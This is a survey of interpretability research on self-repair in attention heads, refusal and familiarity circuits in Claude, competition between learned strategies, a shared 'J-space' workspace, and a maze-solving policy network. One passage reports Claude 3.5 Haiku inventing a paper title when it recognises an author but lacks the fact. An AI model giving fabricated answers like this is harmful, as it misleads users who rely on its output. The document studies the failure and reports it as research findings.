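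Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the right token's logit rose after they replaced a head that had been raising it.

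Part of the compensation comes from normalization, which divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides everything that remains by a smaller number, S′, and the right answer's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

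In an invented example with an original logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, removing the head's contribution changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalization offsets more than half the loss, even if no later head or neuron responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero can change the stream's length more than replacing it with output from another text, which is one reason to avoid zeroing.

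Some MLP neurons also help make up for a removed head. They normally cancel part of what that earlier head writes, and they cancel less when it is gone. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. In a small Pythia model, the neurons that did most of the repair differed from one prompt to the next.

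Rushing and Nanda speculate that a model can compensate for damage it never encountered in training because each layer corrects whatever is still wrong with the draft answer in the residual stream. If an early head doesn't copy a name, the stream still indicates that the name should be copied, and a later head can respond. In support of this, they found that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as they would if the correction had already been made. But induction heads and the heads that record the previous token don't seem to be repaired in this way, so the explanation can't cover every case. Some self-repair, like the part due to normalization, may be a side effect of the intervention.

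Self-repair also makes it hard to predict the combined effect of several changes. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2025), Li and colleagues reported that the effects of interventions on memory and context heads were not necessarily additive. The logits on each run are still sums, but changing one term can change the others.

### A default response that familiar names override

A model may also have to choose between giving an answer and saying that it can't. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku defaults to saying it can't. Features that are active whenever the model acts as an assistant directly support features for being unable to answer the question. Features for names in general also support an "unknown name" feature. Unless something inhibits these features, the model treats a name as unfamiliar and declines to answer.

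Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers inhibit the default response. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan help suppress that response and also support "basketball", while the word "sport" separately raises the logits of sports in general. The researchers confirmed the role of the features for known and unknown answers by steering them. They could make the model respond as if it knew or didn't know an answer, regardless of whether it did.

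This arrangement can fail because a model can recognize a name without recalling the requested fact about the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that declining to answer starts with a score of 5 and a familiar name subtracts 6. If the name is unfamiliar, a weakly supported guess with a score of 1 has almost no chance of winning. If the name is familiar, the score for declining drops to −1, and the same guess wins with a probability of 88%, even though its own score hasn't changed.

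The researchers found some evidence of this failure when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by a particular author. Recognizing the author's name apparently suppressed the default response, but the model did not have the answer and made one up. The researchers could not tell whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge, and it may only produce a plausible guess based on how familiar the name is.

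## How a network comes to favour one learned strategy over another

A model can have two general strategies for answering the same kind of question, just as it can have two possible answers to a single question, such as "Apple" and "Google". With in-weights learning, it relies on associations that training stored in its weights. With in-context learning, it works out a rule from examples in the prompt, and its weights stay the same. If a prompt is "glorp: 7, blick: 2, glorp:", only in-context learning can supply the 7, because the words are invented. Many other prompts allow both strategies, and training determines which one the model uses.

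Researchers mostly study this in small transformers trained on artificial data, where they can calculate exactly what each strategy would predict.

### Four strategies for one task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 tables before training and generated each training sequence from one of them. The model was not told which chain had produced a sequence.

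One strategy is retrieval. The model stores the training chains in its weights, judges how likely each is to have produced the sequence, and averages their predictions:

p(next state) = P(chain 1 | sequence) × T₁ + P(chain 2 | sequence) × T₂ + …

Here T₁ is the probability of that next state under chain 1, given the current state. The alternative, inference, ignores the stored chains and counts what has happened in the sequence so far. If state i has occurred nᵢ times before, and state j came next nᵢⱼ times, then

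p(j after i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + 10)

If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 followed it 10 times, the prediction for state 7 is 11/30, or 37%. Retrieval and inference can each use pairs of consecutive states or, more crudely, only how often each state occurs, which makes four strategies. Retrieval from pairs works best on the training chains, and inference from pairs works best on new ones.

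The models used retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many. After enough training, the error on new chains dropped abruptly when the number of training chains reached around 64. Near this boundary, the strategy also depended on the amount of training. A model trained on 64 chains first used inference from single states and then inference from pairs. After about 1,000 steps it slowly switched to retrieval from pairs, which improved its predictions on the training chains and worsened them on new ones.

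Park and colleagues found that context length can also change which strategy dominates. After 50 states, each state has appeared about five times, so inference has to estimate ten probabilities for each state from about five observations. Retrieval needs less evidence because it only has to identify the chain. After 500 states the counts are much more reliable, and retrieval falls further behind inference on an unfamiliar chain.

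The boundary also depended on model size. A model with a residual stream four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared, presumably because it could memorize more tables.

### A blend of strategies

Between these extremes, the model's output resembles a mixture. Park and colleagues wrote it as

p_model ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the predictions of the four strategies and the weights are positive or zero and sum to one. If inference from pairs has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a state with probability 37%, and retrieval from pairs has a weight of 0.3 and predicts it with 60%, the model should give about 44%. The fits were almost perfect. Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall during training.

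A good fit to the outputs does not prove that the network contains separate mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for them on the same kind of task by ablating one connection at a time. In both strategies based on pairs, the first attention layer attends to the previous state. For inference, the second layer acts as an induction head. For retrieval, it attends broadly and averages information about all the pairs into a task vector, which identifies the chain. The last MLP layer combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction. Copying the task vector from a sequence produced by chain B into a run on chain A made the model predict according to chain B.

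### Why in-context learning can appear and then fade

Retrieval eventually wins on the Markov task because it fits the training chains better, but this doesn't explain why the losing strategy forms at all. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Each sequence showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. Each of the 12,800 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize it instead.

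Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test prompts to find out which strategy was dominant. Early in training, the model followed the swapped labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the model relied increasingly on memorized labels until in-context learning faded. But the final strategy was a hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning. The model produced a memorized label only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, though it could be next to the wrong image.

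Both strategies use the same attention heads in the second layer, which attend from the last image to a label and copy it. The strategies differ in the first layer, where the heads attend to the previous token during in-context learning, as induction requires. Later, these heads attend to their own position instead, and the second-layer heads attend to the label that was paired with the image in training.

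To test this, the researchers joined the second layer as it was at the end of training to first layers saved earlier. Except at the very beginning of training, the combined models reproduced the original rise and fall of in-context learning. When the researchers froze the first layer instead, the behavior stopped changing, so the switch between strategies happens in the first layer.

A further experiment showed that the slower strategy helps the faster one to form. The researchers trained new models on sequences in which the labels changed from prompt to prompt, so only in-context learning could work. Learning stalled for a long time, but it was quick when the second-layer and output weights were fixed at their values from the finished hybrid model.

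Those weights could have kept traces of the earlier in-context phase, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with weights from a model that had seen only sequences that in-context learning can't solve. Weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. The slower strategy apparently builds parts that in-context learning can use, until those parts become too specialized. If the hybrid strategy has fully formed, in-context learning never appears.

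The researchers summarized this mixture of cooperation and competition in a simplified loss:

loss = (error of in-context learning + μ) × (error of the hybrid) + α × (overlap)

Because the errors are multiplied, eliminating either one would be enough if μ were zero. A positive μ gives in-context learning a lasting disadvantage, so the hybrid eventually dominates even if it forms more slowly. The last term penalizes having both first-layer mechanisms at once.

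This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the matching images were usually different drawings of the same character, which are harder to match than identical images. When the researchers used identical images instead, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model with MLP layers, although it had not fully faded in the comparison run at that size either.

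### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same order of events without looking inside the network. They compare a memorizing strategy M, which considers only the tasks in the training data, with a generalizing strategy G, which considers every task that could have been drawn from the same source. The model's prediction is a blend of the two:

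prediction = P × M + (1 − P) × G, where P = sigmoid(η)

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term of η measures fit. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is G's average loss on the training data minus M's. The second term measures complexity, with K_M and K_G estimated from the compressed size of the code and data each strategy needs. Memorizing takes more space because it requires a record of every task. Of the three fitted numbers, γ scales the evidence, α makes it accumulate more slowly as training goes on, and β sets how much complexity counts.

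Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complexity term is 10, γΔL is 0.1 and α is 0.5, so that η = 0.1 × √N − 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and memorizing has a weight of 0.7%. The two strategies have equal weight after 10,000 steps, and memorizing has 99.3% after 22,500. The simpler strategy dominates early, and the better-fitting one takes over as evidence builds up. If more tasks double the complexity term to 20, the strategies become equal after 40,000 steps instead of 10,000.

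Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. They fitted the three numbers to part of the data from 11 training runs, then predicted the model's outputs for other amounts of training and numbers of tasks. They describe the match as almost perfect on both fitted and unseen conditions. Across 72 sets of conditions with different model and task sizes, scores averaged an R² of 0.97 for regression, 0.92 agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. These averages include the fitted conditions, so they may somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts new cases.

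The formula also fits the effect of model size. Wider MLP layers gave a smaller β, so complexity counted less and the models memorized more. But the researchers acknowledge that the compressed size of a program is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn. They also chose tasks on which two strategies account for most of the behavior.

### When a head start decides

Models trained on the same data for the same time can still end up with different strategies. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models from different random starting weights on 94 Markov chains, a number close to the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. Some soon formed an induction head, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. A balance that depends only on the data and the amount of training can't explain this difference.

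Gibson and colleagues explain it as a race. If two circuits, a and b, contribute to the prediction with shares θ and 1 − θ,

prediction = θ × a + (1 − θ) × b

then training raises θ whenever a gives the correct state a higher probability than b does. Each circuit also learns at a rate proportional to its own share, so an early lead tends to grow, much as a router can come to send most tokens to a few experts. The circuit that is ahead can win even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

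To test this, the researchers slowed down learning in the first-layer attention that the induction head depends on. The model then needed about twice as many chains before it generalized. When they sped up memorization by giving the last MLP layer the identity of the chain, the model needed about ten times as many. Slowing the learning didn't change the data or the strategies the network could represent, so the first result is good evidence that speed itself matters.

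The race concerns which strategy a model adopts early in training. A model that has started to generalize may still switch to memorizing later. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit on this switch to storage capacity, and estimate that their network would never switch with more than about 7,000 chains. The trade-off account likewise predicts that the switch comes later as the number of tasks grows.

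Starting weights can also determine which form of in-context learning a network develops. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found sharp boundaries in a simplified transformer between starting weights that led to one in-context circuit and those that led to another.

### Several tasks from one prompt

A trained model can compute an answer without first selecting one task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave language models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks in random order. In one test, the examples were sums with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, 20 of each. Asked for 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also divided their probability among tasks, though usually unevenly.

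The researchers then trained a small GPT-2 model to pick out one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt contained examples of a single task, such as giving the second character or the sixth. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples of these two tasks, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about 50%, and other mixtures shifted the probabilities accordingly. The training data included no mixed prompts, so the ability to run two tasks at once doesn't require them.

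Xiong and colleagues found that in Llama-3 8B, the task vector for a prompt with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. This may be because a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures. When Xiong and colleagues patched their own mixtures of two task vectors into the model, the answers to both tasks received substantial probability. However, unrelated answers received more probability than with a real mixed prompt, so blending task vectors is only part of the mechanism.

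The model spreads probability across the tasks mainly at the start of the answer. Once the program has picked the first token, the model tends to continue with the task that token belongs to. For example, if the answer starts with a French number word, the rest is likely to be French.

### What carries over to large language models

The mixed prompts show that large models can blend tasks while answering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that a formula similar to the trade-off account also describes how Llama-3.1-8B responds to examples. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers typical of a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured how often it answered new questions in the same way. In their formula, the log odds of the persona start at a value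 set by training and rise with the number of examples, while activation steering adds or subtracts a further amount. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. But this concerns how a prompt affects a trained model and doesn't show that strategies competed in the same way during training.

There is some evidence that learned strategies compete during fine-tuning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that when training prompts contained randomly chosen examples, a measure of in-context learning fell quickly while a measure of in-weights learning rose. When the examples were similar to the question, in-weights learning stayed lowest, but the model was more likely to copy labels from the prompt.

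None of these studies followed a large language model through its main training to see whether in-context learning fades. The results from small models don't imply that it must fade. Ordinary text contains a huge variety of patterns, and according to Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, enough variety could delay the change to memorization indefinitely. Text also often repeats exact words, which resembles the condition under which in-context learning persisted in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

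## A small shared set of representations that many parts of the model read

A model may need the same intermediate result for several purposes. For example, if a text implies that someone lives in France without naming the country, the model may next be asked about the country's capital, currency or language. Training could produce a separate copy of the information for each purpose, or a single representation that all the relevant components read. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic presented evidence that large language models have a small set of such shared representations, which they compared to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

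The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop it, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors, so that a person can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. Dehaene and Naccache attribute the workspace to neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex. They expect information to enter the workspace suddenly. About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, activity in this network jumps and then sustains itself, which they call ignition. A weaker stimulus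 causes only local activity that soon dies away.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model could put into words. They then tested whether the model also reasons with these representations, how many it can hold at once, and how widely its components read them. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

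### Reading words from the middle layers

The logit lens applies a transformer's last matrix, which produces the logits, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the stream contains there. The result is less reliable the earlier the layer is, because earlier layers may represent the same information in different directions from the last layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference.

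A small change to the stream at one position affects the final stream at that position and at all later ones. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the relation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x(t), over all texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here x(t) is the stream at position t in the layer under study, and each layer has its own J. To read a stream x, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps:

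readout = softmax(U × norm(J x))

U is the model's last matrix, and norm is the normalization before it. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. If u is the row of U for "spider", then uJ is the lens vector for "spider". Apart from normalization, this is the direction in that layer that most raises the logit of "spider" on average, either immediately or later in the text.

Averaging matters because the effect of a direction varies with the text. A direction for France might make "Paris" more likely where a capital city fits the text, and "euro" more likely where a currency does. Over many texts, these particular effects should mostly average out, leaving the more general tendency to make "France" more likely.

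An older method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix that predicts the model's output from each layer's stream. The researchers found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a likely reason in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published. A fitted matrix learns what the model will probably be representing by the last layer, so it can show "Paris" when the current stream contains only "France". A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation.

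The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors together may span the whole stream. The J-space is therefore not a separate compartment. Gurnee and colleagues define it as all the vectors that can take the form

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_k v_k

where the v's are lens vectors, no strength f is negative, and k is small, usually at most 25. Any stream then has a J-space part, which is the closest vector of this form, and a remainder.

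Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, they tend to show concepts that persist from one token to the next, and after that they mostly show the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack these concepts or the lens fails to read them.

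### How a blended input becomes one country

To find out how a model settles on one interpretation, Gurnee and colleagues gave it inputs that were partly one country and partly another. They replaced the starting vector of a country's name with the blend

(1 − α) × e_B + α × e_A

where e_A and e_B are the vectors for two countries and α runs from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer, they measured how far the stream lay along the line from country B to country A:

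share of A = (x − x_B) · (x_A − x_B) / |x_A − x_B|²

Here x_A and x_B are the streams that the two unblended names produce at the same position and layer. The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, so only the values for blends are informative.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a blend containing 60% of A had a share of roughly 0.6. From about 38% of the model's depth, the share was close to either 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold value of α. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the stream usually ended up near one country or the other, and which one depended on the prompt. The lens readouts changed at the same depth. For the most ambiguous blends, neither country's name ranked highly in earlier layers, but one did from that depth on.

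Because the share doesn't depend on the lens, a flaw in the lens cannot explain the switch. But the stream as a whole also settles on one country, though the J-space part does so somewhat sooner, so the countries may be competing in the ordinary computations of each layer and not specifically for a place in the J-space. Janiak and colleagues had earlier found similarly sharp boundaries in middle layers when inputs changed gradually.

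### How many ideas fit at once

Gurnee and colleagues counted the lens vectors in use by rebuilding each stream from more and more of them, until another vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction did. The typical number in the middle layers was about 25. Together, these vectors accounted for less than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions would explain.

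Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several can belong to one idea. After the model read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words ranked among the top 25 in any middle layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became, and only one or two were present in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model seems to represent the category "animals" through the lens vectors of many individual animals, rather than recalling 80 separate items.

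A new category displaces the old one in the readout. When colors followed eight animals, color words dominated the readout after a single color. In lists of four blocks of 20 words, each category disappeared within a few words after the next one began. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the change of category matters more than the passage of time.

A ranking exaggerates displacement somewhat, because a word that enters the top 25 has to push another out. But the count for unrelated words is far below 25, and the main results held with other cutoffs. Attention heads can also still retrieve displaced animals from their own positions, so the model hasn't necessarily lost them.

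The limit depends on how demanding the contents are. The model could represent two concepts at the same position when told to think about both, but it had difficulty representing one concept while solving a multi-step sum in its J-space.

### How the task affects what enters

The question a model is asked about a text can change what appears in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude used this grammatical information to answer "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared among the top lens tokens. When they asked what part of speech should come next, "adjective" or a close variant appeared at three positions in the passage.

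Line width gave a similar result. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While the model did this on 11 passages, numbers were almost absent from the readouts. When the model was asked how many characters a line had in one passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and it answered 46. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more positions, and it answered "F". Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the two answers to 65 and "S", but not where the model broke the line.

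Direct instructions can also change which concepts appear in the readout. When the researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers. Telling the model to ignore a concept produced a weaker signal than telling it to concentrate on one, but the concept still appeared more than when it wasn't mentioned, in which case it almost never appeared. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did. The researchers compare this to people who think of a white bear because they are trying not to.

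Part of the effect can be explained without this comparison, because an instruction to ignore lemons contains the word "lemons", and a bare mention of a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. A model may also need to represent a concept in order to avoid it. Dehaene and Naccache describe a test they inspired, which used texts that implied a concept. For example, a text about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France. The model was told to name either the implied concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the implied concept's lens vector from the earlier part of the J-space's range hardly affected the model's ability to name that concept, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector from the later part made the model less likely to name the implied concept under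 both instructions.

### Swapping one concept for another

A concept's appearance in a readout doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the stream as

x = a × v_spider + b × v_ant + rest

where "rest" is perpendicular to both lens vectors, and then exchanged a and b. If a was 5 and b was 0.5 (invented numbers), the altered stream contains mostly "ant" and is otherwise unchanged. When the researchers made this swap at every position, Claude's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

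They tried the same kind of swap on 50 prompts that required two steps. The model's top answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the swapped concept. If the vector for "ant" already contained some of the vector for "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

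In a separate test, the researchers measured how much of this depends on the J-space. To get a representation of each intermediate that didn't depend on the lens, they averaged the stream over prompts that implied the intermediate in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split this representation into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 prompts.

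| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the average | 61% |
| Remainder of the average | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space. This is the strongest evidence that the J-space has a special role, because the larger part of the representation had far less effect on the answer.

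The same swap can change the answers to several kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that after an identical swap of "France" for "China" on four prompts about France, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should not have changed all four answers. However, across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 such swaps made the expected answer the top-ranked one, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may represent small numbers in directions that the lens doesn't find, or compute with them elsewhere.

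### What a model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" in the question that followed. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so the lens can show a concept that has no effect on the output.

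The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would not simply block the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and scores for sentiment, grammatical acceptability, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage stayed near normal. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

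The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Another division fits many of the results about as well. Most of the tasks that survived require the model to choose an option, give a verdict or copy words from a passage, while most of those that failed require it to produce its own answer. For example, multiple-choice questions about facts survived, but TriviaQA, where the model must supply the fact, did not. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but that would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space.

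### Heads that pass the contents on

For a representation to work as a broadcast, many components should respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the MLP layers and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions, while the directions that individual neurons write produced about as much as random ones. An MLP layer normally receives many features at once, so its response to a single direction only roughly indicates how it responds in normal use. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read or write J-space patterns as read or write ordinary patterns.

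The researchers also ranked the attention heads in the middle layers by how strongly their OV circuits pass on lens vectors and how well they preserve the differences between those vectors, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. Removing these heads kept 67% of the top 25 lens tokens in the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% with the random heads removed.

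Removing the broadcast heads had a much larger effect on the model's reports about its own activations. In this test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They then added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the user's message. The intact model reported the right concept in up to 54% of trials. Without the broadcast heads, it did so in 9%, while removing random heads did not lower the rate. Because the researchers added the vector at the user's tokens and the model answered later, attention heads had to carry the information forward, and a small group of them apparently carried most of it.

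### How far the comparison with a workspace goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but they list several differences from the brain. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, meaning sudden, all-or-nothing entry to the J-space. Anthropic then added analyses, including the blended-country experiment, but Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated. They propose showing a model that accepts images the same picture at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the picture's content should appear in the J-space suddenly once the contrast is high enough, while activity in earlier layers rises gradually. The blended-country input always contains two strong candidates, so it can show which one wins but not whether a weak one fails to enter.

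The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers only once. Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes for these loops. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, and the model reads back the tokens it has written. Reading back tokens allows reasoning of any length, but only through one token at a time. A transformer also has less need to keep information active, because its attention heads can retrieve what earlier positions computed.

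In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. The claim that these representations form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and current contents influence what comes next, needs more evidence. The unusually broad influence of lens vectors supports this claim less than it seems to, because the lens picks out directions for their effect on the output. Global workspace theory also requires separate modules that the stream connects, and the Anthropic team did not find any. The commentary also notes that the scores for broadcast heads are averages, so each head might pass on only a fragment of the J-space.

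The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" appears as two entries, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. This could make the capacity look smaller than it is, while synonyms and variant spellings could make it look larger. The readout also doesn't show which concepts belong together. If it contains "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand", it can't show who lives where, although the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found contain that information.

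Other researchers have designed networks with a workspace. In the version Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2021, separate modules compete to write to a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The designers specify the modules and the rules for access. Claude's J-space developed during training without anyone specifying these, which Dehaene and Naccache consider the most interesting part of the finding. This also makes the J-space's limits harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues can show that the question affects what enters the J-space, but they have not identified the mechanism that determines which representations enter.

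### A test on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using an advance draft of the paper. Their lens averaged over only 25 short texts. Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims and that he is convinced models store intermediate results in some kind of shared working memory. He is less sure about the detailed properties of the J-space and does not judge whether it resembles a global workspace.

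The individual results were mixed. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words worked well, and so, by his assessment, did tests of associations. Instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. Swapping the item a model was about to name had only a weak effect on what it named. The middle layers were less clearly separate from the rest and looked more like two or three overlapping bands.

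On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers somewhat, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction for capitals, replacing France with China also moves the answer towards Beijing, without any second step of reasoning. The timing of the swaps in Claude is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but the Qwen experiment does not rule it out. The tests of arithmetic and planned rhymes failed altogether, and Nanda says experimental error or the weaker model could be the cause. The evidence that a model reasons through its J-space still comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

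## How networks choose among possible actions and plans

A network that plays a game receives the current position and computes a probability for each possible action, much as a language model does for each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely. A network is called model-free if its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its actions. There is evidence that such networks can rely on simple tendencies, such as moving towards anything that resembles a goal, and that they can learn to work out a sequence of moves in advance.

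### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a 3.5-million-parameter network rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

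In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated at some square, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Because walls can make the route to a nearby square long, this preference looks more like a response to visible cheese than a calculation of the route.

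About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the values are high where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also have some other influence on the action.

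Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, although the cheese was elsewhere. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

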